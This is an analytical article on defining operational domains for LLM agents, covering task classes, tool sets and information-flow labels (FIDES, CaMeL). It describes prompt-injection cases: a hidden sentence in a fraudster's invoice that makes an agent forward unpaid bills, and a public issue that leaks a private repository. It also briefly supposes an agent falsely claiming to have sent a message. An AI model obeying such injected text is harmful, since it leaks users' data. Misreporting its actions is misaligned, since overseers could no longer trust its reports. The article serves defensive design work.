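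Yao and colleagues also measured consistency, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* attempts at a task, averaged over the tasks. If an agent succeeds in *c* of *n* trials of one task, they estimate that chance by dividing the number of ways to choose *k* trials from the *c* successes by the number of ways to choose *k* from all *n*. For example, an agent that succeeds in three of four trials has an estimated chance of 3/6, or 0.5, of succeeding in both of two attempts.

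GPT-4o completed about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt, but it succeeded on all eight attempts for fewer than 25% of them. If every task had had the same 61% chance of success, that share would have been about 2%, so the model must have been much more reliable on some tasks than on others. This helps developers draw the boundary of a task class, because they can exclude a group of requests that usually fail if people can recognise the group. Results from 2024 already showed that tasks needing more database changes were harder. In 19% of the failures, the agent had dealt with only part of a compound request.

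### Policy sentences as checkable rules

*Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) studies how much of a written policy ordinary code can enforce. It distinguishes domain-specific agents, which have a fixed scope of tasks and only the tools relevant to it, from general-purpose agents, which take on open-ended tasks with broad tools. The airline agent is domain-specific. Claude Code is general-purpose because it can edit files, run commands and use the internet, even though its name suggests a single kind of work.

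The distinction affects whether anyone can write the rules down. In April 2026 Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 tests of agent security and safety. Forty-nine gave the agent no safety policy, and 19 gave only goals, such as refusing anything "unsafe", without defining the term. Only five had general rules that someone could check against the agent's actions, and all five tested domain-specific agents. A narrow scope makes such rules possible but doesn't guarantee them, since the other 20 tests of domain-specific agents lacked them.

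Hong and colleagues then examined three policies sentence by sentence. The airline policy had 120 sentences, of which 51 were requirements the agent could fulfil, and code could enforce 42 of those. Code could enforce 17 of 18 such requirements for an in-car voice assistant and 34 of 57 for a medical records assistant. The researchers generated the medical policy with language models because the original test had none. Overall, code could enforce 93 of 126 requirements, or 74%. Most needed only a simple check before a tool runs, such as checking that a ticket belongs to the customer who wants to cancel it.

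The researchers ran the agents with and without these checks:

| Agent and model | Tasks with a violation, without checks | With checks | Tasks completed, without checks | With checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 0% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 0% | 68% | 70% |
| In-car assistant, GPT-5 | 21% | 0% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 0% | 59% | 67% |

The zeros follow from the design, because the checks reject every tool call that breaks a rule they encode, and the violation counts leave out rules that code cannot enforce. The effect on completed tasks is more informative, because a common objection to such checks is that they stop agents from doing their work. The gains for the in-car and medical assistants were statistically significant, although the medical gain was not significant in a comparison with an agent that wrote its own web requests. Neither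 airline gain was significant, and GPT-5's was one more task out of 50, but the checks did no visible harm. Hong and colleagues suggest that rejected calls help the agent because it can learn from the error message which rule it broke and try something else.

The nine airline rules that code couldn't enforce depend mostly on meaning. For example, the agent must not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it. Hong and colleagues point out that a developer could instead block the compensation tools until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". Code can check that, but the tools would stay blocked for a customer who writes "I'd like something for the night I spent at the airport".

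The enforceable rules avoid this difficulty because they apply to the agent's actions. An airline can stop its agent from cancelling a stranger's ticket without classifying the request. If its operating domain uses task class as an attribute, however, the airline needs a list of classes and must assign each request to one.

### Three existing lists of tasks

The longest list comes from labour statistics. O*NET, a database sponsored by the US Department of Labor, describes hundreds of occupations through nearly 20,000 short task statements. Anthropic's Economic Index, first published in February 2025, uses a language model to match conversations with Claude to these statements, to show which kinds of work people use it for. The statements suit that purpose because a few mismatches hardly change the overall picture, but they leave out too much to serve as permitted values. A manager can learn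 roughly what a human clerk's job is from a statement about making and confirming reservations, and the clerk's training supplies the rest. The statement doesn't specify whether the task includes cancellations, or how much of a customer's money the clerk may spend. Similar statements also recur across occupations, so one request can match several of them.

OpenAI's GDPval, released in September 2025, is far more specific. Experienced professionals from 44 occupations wrote its 1,320 tasks, basing them on their own work. Many tasks include reference files, and each requires a finished product such as a report or a spreadsheet. Other professionals compare a model's product with a human one without knowing which is which. A developer could cite the results as evidence that a model can do certain work.

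GDPval averages 30 tasks per occupation but has no rule for deciding whether a new request is similar enough to belong to the same class. *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* points out that engineers need clear boundaries to assess how much of a domain their tests cover. Thirty tasks might cover most of a bookkeeper's requests or very few of them. The first version of GDPval also supplied the full assignment at the start, whereas an airline customer may reveal halfway through the conversation that the ticket belongs to someone else.

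The European Union's AI Act of 2024 uses a definition instead of a list. A system's "intended purpose" is the use its provider intends, "including the specific context and conditions of use", as stated in the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. This is the closest of the three to an ODD, since the provider writes it and can include conditions other than the task. It also has legal consequences, because the Act treats systems with certain purposes, such as screening job applicants, as high-risk. A company that repurposes a system that wasn't high-risk for a high-risk use can take on the provider's obligations.

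The definition leaves the level of detail largely to the provider. "Assisting airline customers" and "moving existing economy bookings to another date" could both serve as statements of purpose, but testing an agent on the second would be poor evidence of how it performs on the first. The Act partly accounts for requests outside the stated purpose by requiring providers of high-risk systems to consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning uses that depart from the intended purpose but may well result from ordinary human behaviour.

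Too broad a label can hide large differences in performance. Sierra's 2026 release added a customer service test for a bank, in which the agent has to find the relevant rules among 698 documents. GPT-5.2 completed about 25% of the tasks, and about 40% when it was given exactly the documents it needed. GPT-5.5 later reached 37.4%, according to Sierra. Under the vehicle standards' rule on general attributes, a developer with good airline results who listed "customer service" in the operating domain would also include banking work, where leading models failed most of the test's tasks.

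### Why road type is easier to establish

Road types are also names, with no unit of measurement. Khastgir lists motorways, radial, distributor and minor roads, slip roads, parking and shared space. In *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) turned ISO's taxonomy into a template that a computer can check, with both numbers and named values. Lane width must be between 2.7 and 3.2 metres, and the direction of travel must be either right-hand or left-hand. The software can reject an invalid entry of either kind.

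Lacking a unit therefore does not disqualify task class. A named category can meet ISO's objectivity requirement if different observers following the same procedure choose the same name quickly enough.

Road type meets this demand largely because the highway authority has already classified the roads, and the result appears on signs and maps. Khastgir's description of distributor roads, which "generally have low to moderate capacity", is quite vague, but a car never has to apply it. A customer's message arrives without a label, so the agent, or other software that reads the message first, has to infer the class from the wording, and two careful readers may disagree.

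Suppose a customer writes to the airline agent, "rebook my flight and tell my employer why I'm late". The sentence contains at least four pieces of work:

1. **Change the booking.** The agent finds the reservation, offers later flights, obtains a yes and collects any difference in fare. This is squarely within its class.
2. **Establish the reason.** If the airline delayed a connecting flight, a flight status tool may show it. If the customer overslept, only the customer knows.
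3. **Write the explanation.** This is personal correspondence. The policy bars the agent from giving information that neither the customer nor the tools have provided, but a short note based on known facts might be acceptable.
4. **Send it to the employer.** The agent has no tool for sending email, and doing so would disclose travel details to a third party.

The policy has no clear rule for this request, which is only partly within the agent's scope. Its transfer rule refers to "the request", as if each request were wholly inside or outside that scope. The agent could rebook the flight and decline the rest, pass everything to a person, or rebook and offer a note for the customer to send. A reasonable manager could defend any of these. The agent would have to rebook before writing the note, because the note should include the new arrival time.

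The test's scoring would not settle the matter either, because the correct database would contain the new flight and nothing about the employer. An agent that falsely claimed to have sent the note and one that declined to send it would both pass, unless the task's author had also required particular words in the agent's messages.

A car journey can also combine several classes of road, such as side streets and motorways, but the car is on only one at a time, and its map shows where each begins. The parts of the customer's sentence overlap, and their classes can depend on facts the sentence leaves out. For example, if the employer paid for the ticket and must approve changes, telling the employer is arguably part of the rebooking.

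Splitting a request into smaller parts is of limited help because someone still has to decide where one part ends. "Tell my employer", for example, could count as one task or three. Two people would agree on the number of database changes, which predicted failure in the shop test. But that count comes from the correct solution, which nobody has in live use when the agent must accept or refuse the request.

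### Forms and narrow tools

A developer can restore an objective measure of the task class by removing free-text input. An airline could offer customers a form with three choices: change a flight, cancel a booking or add a bag. The customer's selection then gives the class directly, as with the direction of travel in Skoglund and colleagues' template, and the form has no field for mentioning an employer.

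*Communication Policy Evolution for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) describes a less rigid arrangement, in which the airline agent can show the customer a page with forms and options instead of typing a question. The model writes the page, including its options, so the page is a weaker boundary than a form the airline has fixed in advance.

Replacing free text with a form would make the agent less useful. In one of Yao and colleagues' examples, a customer asks to change a basic economy flight, which the policy does not allow. The agent should instead propose cancelling the ticket and booking another. A customer who selected "change a flight" on a simple form might get only a refusal. Many people also contact customer service because the website's form had no option for their problem, and adding an "other" box would bring free text back.

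Alternatively, the developer can leave the conversation open and define the task class by what the agent can change. In the original test, the agent can alter the reservations database only through six listed tools, whatever the customer writes. Two inspectors would therefore draw the boundary of the class in the same place, though how well tool access works as a limit in its own right is a separate question. Hong and colleagues' checks can narrow the class further, to the customer's own tickets or to flights that haven't departed.

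This boundary doesn't cover what the agent tells people. In February 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a customer whom its chatbot had misled about bereavement fares. The wrong answer was enough to cause the harm, and a limit on database changes would not have prevented it. Customers who deliberately try to get around the limits make the problem harder.

A workable entry for the airline agent would therefore need to cover both its actions and its messages. It might permit "changes, cancellations and baggage for the customer's own reservations, under the policy dated 1 March", and allow the agent to write only about those reservations. Code could enforce most of the limits on changes, but someone would have to read the messages to check that the agent had written only about the reservations.

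## Tool sets: plant-control agents given five levels of tools

An airline can limit what its agent changes by choosing the agent's tools, regardless of what customers write. An operating domain could therefore include the tool set as an attribute. The case for including it is stronger if tools affect how well an agent works, and an experiment on two simulated plants measured that effect. It is less clear whether a tool is a condition the agent works in or part of the agent. Vehicle engineers have disagreed similarly about speed.

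### Two plants and twelve classes of task

In *Task-Aware Harness Provisioning for LLM Agents in Mission-Critical Infrastructure Operations*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave one agent five different tool sets and asked it about two simulated plants. One is a data hall with ten racks of liquid-cooled servers, and the other is a small power grid with 14 substations and six generators.

The researchers avoided the usual task labels, such as "diagnosis" and "prediction", because engineers in different fields use them differently. Instead, they sorted tasks by three properties:

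- whether the agent has to report something or choose an action
- whether the task concerns the present or the future
- whether it concerns a measured signal, a hidden state, or the plant's mechanisms (its layout, physics and control rules).

This gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 classes. Each plant had ten tasks per class, for a total of 240 tasks across both plants. In the data hall, for example, the agent might have to report the water temperature at one outlet, estimate the temperature of a metal plate that has no sensor, or find the lowest pump speed that keeps the hottest outlet within 305 kelvin (about 32 °C).

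These classes are more clearly defined than "airline reservations", but assigning work to them still takes judgement. When three language models sorted about 1,220 research papers into the same classes, all three agreed on the full classification for only 46% of them, though a paper is harder to classify than a single question.

The agent ran on GPT-5.4 and had up to 20 rounds of tool calls and five minutes per task. Lin and colleagues ran every task three times with each tool set. They scored each answer from 0 to 1 by averaging the result of a fixed rule with a grade from another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was not told what tools the agent had. Each level in the table includes the tools of the levels above it. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and developers usually pay for each one.

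| Level | Tools added | Cooling: score | Cooling: tokens per task | Grid: score | Grid: tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 0.25 | 346 | 0.19 | 1,021 |
| 2 | Reference material, web search | 0.22 | 866 | 0.20 | 2,012 |
| 3 | Sensor histories and statistics | 0.58 | 11,617 | 0.50 | 14,716 |
| 4 | Plant layout, physical limits and checks | 0.56 | 16,923 | 0.57 | 18,179 |
| 5 | Simulator | 0.68 | 17,794 | 0.77 | 13,265 |

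The harness enforced each level by leaving tools out of the list of functions the model received. When the simulator was excluded, the model could not call it, so the restriction did not depend on the model obeying an instruction. The harness also returned data only up to the task's current time, so the agent could not look up the future it was supposed to predict.

### What more tools did

Most of the improvement came at level 3, when the agent could first see the plant's data. The simulator helped in both plants, but in the data hall it raised the average time per task from 17 to 50 seconds. In the grid it cut the time from 13 to 8 seconds and used fewer tokens, presumably because one calculation replaced a series of lookups.

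The averages conceal some large differences between classes:

| Task class | Plant | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate a hidden quantity now | Cooling | 0.59 | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| Estimate a hidden quantity now | Grid | 0.23 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| Predict the effect of a changed setting | Cooling | 0.34 | 0.53 | 0.78 |
| Decide whether a hidden quantity calls for action | Grid | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.65 |

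On tasks about hidden quantities, the extra tools lowered the cooling agent's average score from 0.59 to 0.46 but raised the grid agent's from 0.23 to 0.90. Lin and colleagues found that agents with the cooling simulator ran hypothetical cases when they could have read the trend in the data, and sometimes used up their rounds that way. Agents with too few tools either declined to answer or guessed from typical values. Each average covers only ten tasks, and the cooling agent's fall isn't much larger than the variation between runs, so the grid agent's rise is much firmer evidence.

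Lin and colleagues then used half the tasks to find the lowest level that came within 0.05 of the best score for each class, and tested those levels on the other half. In the data hall, the chosen levels used 14% fewer tokens than giving the agent every tool, with no significant difference in score. In the grid, they used 12% fewer tokens but significantly lowered the score, from 0.81 to 0.76. The chosen levels were also rather unstable, changing in 10 of 24 cases when the researchers repeated the selection with the other half of the tasks. When asked to pick its own level, the model scored lower than it did with every tool, at 0.63 against 0.65 in the data hall and 0.74 against 0.81 in the grid.

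Another variant started the agent at the chosen level and gave it every tool if it failed a check of its own work. This raised the data hall score from 0.65 to 0.72, using 15% more tokens than full provision. In the grid, it still fell short of full provision. This variant also widens the agent's access when a task is going badly, whereas the autonomy envelope of Bensalem and colleagues may only tighten when conditions worsen. Widening access is reasonable if the extra tool is a simulator, but much less reasonable if the tool opens a real valve.

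None of the tools in this experiment lets an agent operate the plant. When a task calls for an action, the agent names one, and a program compares its answer with the best option in the simulation. The results therefore show how extra information and calculation affect an agent's answers, and Lin and colleagues leave security and operational risks to later work. Their levels rank agents by access to the plant, not by exposure to outsiders. An agent at level 2 can search the web and read text written by strangers, but it cannot yet read the plant's sensors.

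### One email tool, with and without a limit

A vehicle is fairly easy to separate from its surroundings. *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles* (2024) describes a vehicle that perceives the world through sensors and acts on it through actuators such as brakes. The sensors and actuators belong to the vehicle, while the ODD covers only its surroundings. The equipment still affects the ODD's limits. In an example from the University of York's *1.1.2 Defining the operating environment*, cameras may work poorly in bright sunlight at oblique angles, so the ODD description should include the lighting.

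An agent's tool combines roles that are separate in a car. An email tool can work as a sensor when it searches a mailbox and as an actuator when it sends a message. Adding the tool also expands the agent's environment, because without it the agent has no mailbox to read and nobody to write to, whereas adding a camera to a car doesn't change the road it is on.

Suppose the accounts agent from the invoice example has a tool for sending email, and the harness accepts only addresses inside the company. An administrator later removes that limit so the agent can answer suppliers. The model, the tool's name, the office, the ledger and the suppliers all stay the same. But if the agent obeys the hidden sentence in the fraudster's invoice and forwards the list of unpaid bills, the fraudster now receives it, whereas the harness would have blocked the email before the change.

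### Keeping tools outside the domain

One response is to treat the tool set as part of the agent's configuration, along with its model and instructions, and to use the operating domain only for the agent's surroundings. J3016 makes a comparable separation. In slides published by the US road safety regulator, SAE International treats the levels of automation as independent of any ODD restrictions.

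SAE took the same side in a United Nations working group drafting rules for automated driving. According to the group's notes, reproduced in Law Insider's *Operational Design Domain (ODD) definition*, SAE supported China's proposal to add a footnote limiting the ODD to external conditions. In SAE's example, a system's own limit of 60 km/h is an internal constraint, while operating on roads with limits of up to 120 km/h is an ODD condition. The UK objected that current standards count a vehicle's maximum speed as part of the ODD. The Netherlands agreed with the UK, pointing to a lane-keeping system whose ODD restricts it to a single lane. The group put the footnote in brackets, leaving the matter open. China also proposed a broader term, "operational design conditions", because an ODD leaves out the driver's state, according to a meeting record on GlobalAutoRegs.

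Feng, McDonald and Zhang argue in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) that an agent's autonomy is a design decision separate from its capability and environment. They define autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to work without its user, and distinguish five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. In their example, a user asks about the economic impact of generative AI in the United States, and the agent has the same model, tools and computer at every level. At the operator level, the user does the planning and the agent suggests search queries. At the observer level, the agent produces the whole report, and the user can only watch or switch it off.

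The example is a good reason to separate autonomy from tools. Feng and colleagues add further support by comparing an agent that has only a calculator but runs all day unsupervised with one that has many tools but keeps asking for advice. But neither example separates tools from the environment. In the report-writing example, the tools include web browsing and code execution, and the environment includes a web browser and a terminal, so the two largely overlap.

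By keeping the environment separate from the agent's tools, the company could describe the accounts office's suppliers, ledger and working hours once, then compare three agents with different tools against that description, much as a city can compare shuttles. But removing the email limit would leave the description unchanged, so a manager who relied on it would miss the change that let the fraudster receive the list. The company could record the change by adding outside mailboxes to the agent's environment. The environment would then depend on what the tool can reach, so the two would no longer be separate.

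### Putting tools inside the domain

The alternative is to include tools among the permitted conditions. The vehicle standards offer some precedent, since they count the vehicle's speed as an attribute. An author may also list the vehicle's abilities, and Khastgir suggests doing this to describe a degraded mode after bad weather or an internal fault. *A new Taxonomy for Automated Driving* (2024) includes the vehicle's velocity limit as a category, and its lowest band, for walking pace and parking, is set at 7 km/h.

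Other work includes still more of the system. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) covers remotely driven vehicles, which may lose their connection to the driver. It limits the domain to conditions in which the vehicle can still reach a safe state without the driver or the connection. It also discusses an "operational envelope" for ships, proposed by Rødseth and colleagues, which adds the abilities of human operators and the available fallbacks. These approaches do not agree on what to include. DGITM (2022), a paper from the French transport ministry, lists vehicle behaviour among the descriptors that only some frameworks count as part of the ODD.

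Even physical attributes can belong to both the environment and the vehicle. In *ODD-Centric Contextual Sensitivity Analysis Applied To A Non-Linear Vehicle Dynamics Model* (2023), the friction between tyre and road is both an ODD attribute that describes the surface and a parameter in the vehicle model.

The precedent of speed supports including limits on how an agent uses its tools, but not a list of installed tools. A speed limit restricts how a vehicle uses equipment it already has, and no author lists the accelerator as an operating condition. The equivalent for an agent would be "email to company addresses only" or "payments up to £5,000". This supports including the limit in the email example, and removing that limit would then require a new operating domain.

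A limit of this kind differs from a limit on rainfall because the harness enforces it. A car can drive into a storm, but the accounts agent can't send outside mail while the harness rejects every outside address. The agent therefore doesn't need to monitor this boundary or have a fallback for crossing it.

The surroundings can still change what the limit allows. "Accounts-team" may be a company address that delivers to a list of people. If a colleague adds an outside auditor to the list, the agent can send mail outside the company without any change to its configuration. An author who records only the tool's limit will miss this change, while describing only the surroundings would miss the administrator's change. A machine-readable description of the tool would probably not show that the auditor was added either, because the list's membership is stored elsewhere.

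### Tying evidence to a pair

Developers can avoid choosing between these approaches by attaching their evidence to a particular configuration working in particular conditions. If either the configuration or the conditions change, they have no evidence for the new combination until someone checks it. Butcher (2022), reporting on ASAM's work, similarly says that a vehicle's ODD must remain valid throughout the vehicle's service life "for a particular configuration".

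The definition in *From Self-Adaptation to Self-Evolution Leveraging the Operational Design Domain* can express this formally. The ODD of a system *S* is a set of working points (*u*, *c*), where *c* is an operating context and *u* is the utility the system provides there. Every point in the set must satisfy the design conditions. The set is specific to *S*, and an agent with another tool is a different system, so its developers must find out which working points it has.

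Feng and colleagues propose an institution that would work much like this. An outside body, such as a government institute or a testing organisation, would issue an "autonomy certificate" stating the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate. Each certificate would cover a specific model, prompts, tools and environment. The developer would submit a working agent and an argument, backed by evidence, that it never acts above that level, and the outside body would run its own tests. A change to the tools or the environment could invalidate the certificate. Their example is a new tool that can alter a database, which gives the agent more occasions to ask for approval. A minor update could go through a faster review.

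Lin and colleagues' results support retesting an agent after giving it a new tool. Their simulator couldn't change anything in the plant, yet the agent's scores on some tasks fell after they added it. A developer who had tested the cooling agent at level 3 could not safely assume it would do the same work as well at level 5.

Complete retesting would take a lot of computation, however. Testing five tool sets in two plants took 3,600 runs and nearly 35 million tokens, not counting grading tokens. That was possible because the levels are cumulative. The cooling agent has 14 tools at level 5, and if developers could switch each one on or off separately, there would be 16,384 tool sets to test.

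Evidence about which tools to give an agent may also still apply after a change of model. Lin and colleagues chose tool levels with GPT-5.4, then used them for a smaller model, Qwen3.5-27B. With those levels, Qwen scored 0.73 in the data hall and 0.80 in the grid, compared with 0.71 and 0.81 when it had every tool. It did worse with levels based on a single run of Qwen itself, scoring 0.63 and 0.76. Careful measurement on GPT-5.4 was therefore a better guide than a single run of Qwen, at least for choosing tools. The agent's success rate would still need measuring again, and Lin and colleagues advise checking their levels before using them with a new model or harness.

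The size of a change is a poor guide to its importance, so a faster review for minor changes would save effort but could miss important ones. The administrator let the email tool reach any address by deleting one line, without adding a tool. A reviewer would learn more by asking what the agent can now read, change or reach that it couldn't before.

For most agents, tying evidence to a pair seems the best of these approaches. The tool list and model version belong in the configuration, which the operating domain should identify. Limits on how the agent uses its tools belong in the domain itself, as a vehicle's speed does. The accounts agent's statement would then contain "email to company addresses only" and name the configuration its developers had tested under that limit.

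### Shells and browsers

This arrangement works well for tools with one function. A shell that runs any command the agent types, or a browser that can open any page and press any button, is much harder to fit in. Both are common in agents that write code or do research.

If tools belong to the configuration, "shell" is a single entry that covers every program on the computer and any program the agent writes itself. If tools belong in the domain, the vehicle standards' rule on general attributes makes the author responsible for everything a shell can do, which on many computers includes sending email. The limit on the accounts agent's email tool would achieve little if the agent could send the same message through the shell.

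General tools also weaken the rule that a new tool requires new evidence, because the agent can gain abilities without anyone adding a tool. A website that the agent already uses might add a payment button, or the agent might install a program during a task. The recorded configuration would not change, so nothing would prompt a retest.

Lin and colleagues' way of enforcing their levels depends on narrow tools for the same reason. Leaving the simulator out of the tool list works only if no remaining tool can start it. If the level 3 agent had also been given a shell on the computer that ran the simulator, it might have launched the simulator itself, and the experiment would no longer have had five distinct levels.

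An author who allows a shell therefore has to set limits on the computer it runs on, including the files and passwords there and the network addresses it can contact. For a browser, the limits would cover the sites it can open and the accounts it is logged in to. A browser confined to twelve supplier sites could still place an order on any site where it was logged in.

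## Data sensitivity: agents that track labels on what they read

The limit on the accounts agent's email tool applies to the address but not the content. If the agent can also open the payroll folder, it could email everyone's salary to a colleague in sales, and the harness would allow it because the address is inside the company. An operating domain can prevent this with a limit on data sensitivity, the counterpart of a vehicle's special zones, provided the harness tracks what the agent has read.

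Information flow control labels data by secrecy and trustworthiness, and restricts where the labelled data may go. Costa, Köpf and colleagues built it into an agent at Microsoft and named the system FIDES (*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, 2025).

### How labels combine

The mathematics is much older than language models. *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (Denning, 1976) assigns each piece of data to a security class and defines when information may flow from one class to another. The classes form a lattice, so any two have a least upper bound, the lowest class that may receive information from both. Anything computed from two inputs belongs in that class. If the result could go in a lower class, someone could add zero to a secret number and put the result in a public file.

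A FIDES label has two parts. Integrity is either trusted or untrusted, depending on whether an attacker could have tampered with the data. Secrecy is either public or secret or, in a finer version, the set of people who may read the data. When an agent mixes data, the result is untrusted if any input was, and only people who may read every input may read the result. With ⊔ for the least upper bound:

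(trusted, {Ann, Ben, Cy}) ⊔ (untrusted, {Ben, Cy, Dee}) = (untrusted, {Ben, Cy})

The harness combines the labels of everything the model has read into one label for the session. Because it cannot tell precisely which passages led the model to propose a particular tool call, FIDES gives the call the label of the whole session. Ordinary code then checks the label against the tool's policy before the call runs. There are two basic rules:

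- Trusted action: the agent may take a consequential action only if the session is trusted.
- Permitted flow: the agent may send data only to people who may read it.

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) is a follow-up also led from Microsoft. It lets a tool that sends data out satisfy either rule, but other consequential tools must satisfy the trusted-action rule.

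### One run, step by step

Suppose a payroll clerk asks the agent to look up the legal minimum wage on a public website, find any employees in the salary file who earn less, and email the list to the company's outside accountant. Only the clerk and the finance director may read the salary file.

| Step | Label of the new text | Session label afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Agent receives the clerk's request | Trusted, anyone may read | Trusted, anyone may read |
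| Agent reads the web page | Untrusted, anyone may read | Untrusted, anyone may read |
| Agent reads the salary file | Trusted, clerk and director only | Untrusted, clerk and director only |
| Agent tries to email the accountant | None | Unchanged, and the harness blocks the call |

The email breaks both rules, since the session is untrusted and the accountant may not read the salary file. An email to the finance director would satisfy the permitted-flow rule. If the agent had never opened the web page, the session would still be trusted, and even the email to the accountant could be sent. Costa and colleagues accept this because they can assume the disclosure is intentional when the session contains no untrusted text. A stricter company could require every email to satisfy both rules.

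The result doesn't depend on the order in which the agent reads the page and the file, or on whether the page contains an attack. A legitimate government website has the same effect as a fraudster's if the harness labels both untrusted.

### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

The harness blocked that email only because three conditions coincided. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) warned that an attacker can steal data from an agent that has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. Each of these is ordinary for an office agent.

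Microsoft's *Information-flow control* describes a coding assistant with all three. A stranger opens an issue (a public bug report or request) that asks for material from a private code repository. An assistant with access to both the issue and the repository may post the private material as a public comment. Under Microsoft's policy, an agent that has read both untrusted and private text can't post to a public channel. An agent that has worked only in public repositories, or only in private ones, can finish without asking anyone.

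An operating domain that permits payroll files, public web pages and external email in three separate rows also permits the dangerous combination of all three. Excluding that combination would require a rule that makes one attribute depend on others, such as "external email only in sessions that have not read both payroll data and outside text". A lower speed limit in rain is the same kind of rule.

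Secrecy labels can also prevent a leak when there is no attacker. In another of Microsoft's examples, Alex asks an assistant to deal with unanswered emails. Priya has sent a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't authorised to see the figures, has asked about them. After the assistant reads both messages, the labels allow only Alex to read its reply, so it can't send the reply to Marco on its own.

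### Hiding text from the planner

An agent that reads everything directly can no longer take most of its useful actions once it reads its first outside email. FIDES avoids some of this by hiding data from the model. When a tool returns something with a more restrictive label than the session's, the harness stores it in a variable and gives the model only the variable's name. The model can pass that name to another tool, so it can forward three emails without reading them. The decision to forward them is still trusted, although their content isn't.

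If the task requires a summary, a second model with no tools reads the variable and stores its answer in a new variable. An injected instruction can corrupt the summary but can't trigger a tool call. In the payroll run, the second model could compare the web page with the salary file, and the email to the accountant would then satisfy the trusted-action rule. A malicious page might still get the second model to list every salary, but the list would go only to the accountant, because the address came from the clerk.

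Some plans depend on the content itself, such as creating a calendar entry if an email asks for a meeting. FIDES can restrict the second model's answer to yes or no. A policy may accept that answer even when it comes from untrusted text, because an attacker controls only one bit, whereas a free-form answer could carry new instructions. The agent can also open the variable and read the full text, but this makes the session label more restrictive.

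### The cost in completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings and a set of prompt injection attacks. With GPT-4o and no policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against a basic agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, Costa and colleagues counted no successes against either. AgentDojo's scoring recorded three against FIDES, but they discounted these after inspecting the runs. One of their reasons for discounting such cases was that the policy permitted the action.

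The zero also depends on how they assigned the labels. They marked as untrusted every field that any attack in the benchmark used, but a real office has no list of the fields attackers will use. GitHub's tool server for agents, for example, labels everything from a private repository as trusted, which is correct only if nobody has pasted an outsider's text there.

The checks had a large effect on ordinary work, even with no attack under way:

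| Setting | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Averaged over the four settings, adding checks to the basic agent lowered completion from 84% to 42%, and FIDES recovered only eight points of that loss. Travel is the exception because its policy lets many tools run in untrusted sessions as long as nothing confidential leaks, so the checks rarely interfere, and GPT-4o's difficulty with variables holds FIDES back. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES's travel score rose from 41% to 68%.

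Most of the failures were intended. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the trusted-action rule is meant to prevent. The right steps depended on the data in about 43% of the Slack tasks and 44% of the banking tasks, but in only 5% of the workspace tasks. The number of tasks that fail under a data limit therefore depends heavily on the task class, so a developer has to consider data limits and task classes together.

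Kolluri and colleagues object to comparing these agents with an unprotected one, because companies usually make an unprotected agent ask before any consequential action. They instead measured the share of tasks that agents completed without any human approval, and labels increased that share. With o3-mini, a basic agent that had to ask before every consequential action completed 24.3% of tasks this way, one with label checks 35.5%, and FIDES 50.1%. Their own agent, Prudentia, reached 59.1% by using the same machinery but telling the model about the labels and policies, so that it could take them into account when planning.

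### CaMeL's fixed plan

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, also from 2025, separates planning from reading more strictly. A planning model turns the user's request into a program, which a separate executor runs. According to *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), this design requires a custom interpreter for a subset of Python. Kolluri and colleagues point out that CaMeL's plan cannot depend on what the tools return, whereas FIDES can open a variable and revise its plan.

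*SecureClaw* (2026) ran an adapted version of CaMeL on AgentDojo. None of the 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks. Because CaMeL was adapted, comparing these results directly with FIDES's scores would be unreliable.

Results with newer models are better, though uneven. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), CaMeL reduced GPT-5.5's success on 112 industrial maintenance tasks from 87.5% to 82.1%, and the much weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's from 64.3% to 20.5%. Losses in the paper tended to be smaller for more capable models, but Claude Fable 5 fell from 88.4% to 67.0%, a bigger drop than the older GPT-4.1's. On a different benchmark, Fable 5 lost only about seven points when refusals were excluded.

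CaMeL's fixed plan can also save computation. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) found that, for agents that operate a computer through its screen, a CaMeL-based design added 1.88 times the unprotected agent's tokens. A FIDES-based design, which calls the planner again at every step with the full history, added 29.6 times.

### Why this attribute is unlike weather

An agent's session label changes with what the agent reads. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026), in *APPA*, prove that each reading leaves the label unchanged or makes it more restrictive, so once the label blocks a call, further reading cannot unblock it. The agent's own work therefore moves it towards the edge of its domain, and the more sources it consults, the fewer actions it may have left. Rain, by contrast, starts and stops regardless of what a car does, and a car that waits under a bridge may soon be back inside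 its ODD.

A car that drives itself into a restricted zone can drive out again, but an agent that has read sensitive data can leave the restriction only by starting a new session. Even that fails if the agent saves what it has read and the harness doesn't save the label. *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that keep data between requests, therefore starts each check from the stored labels.

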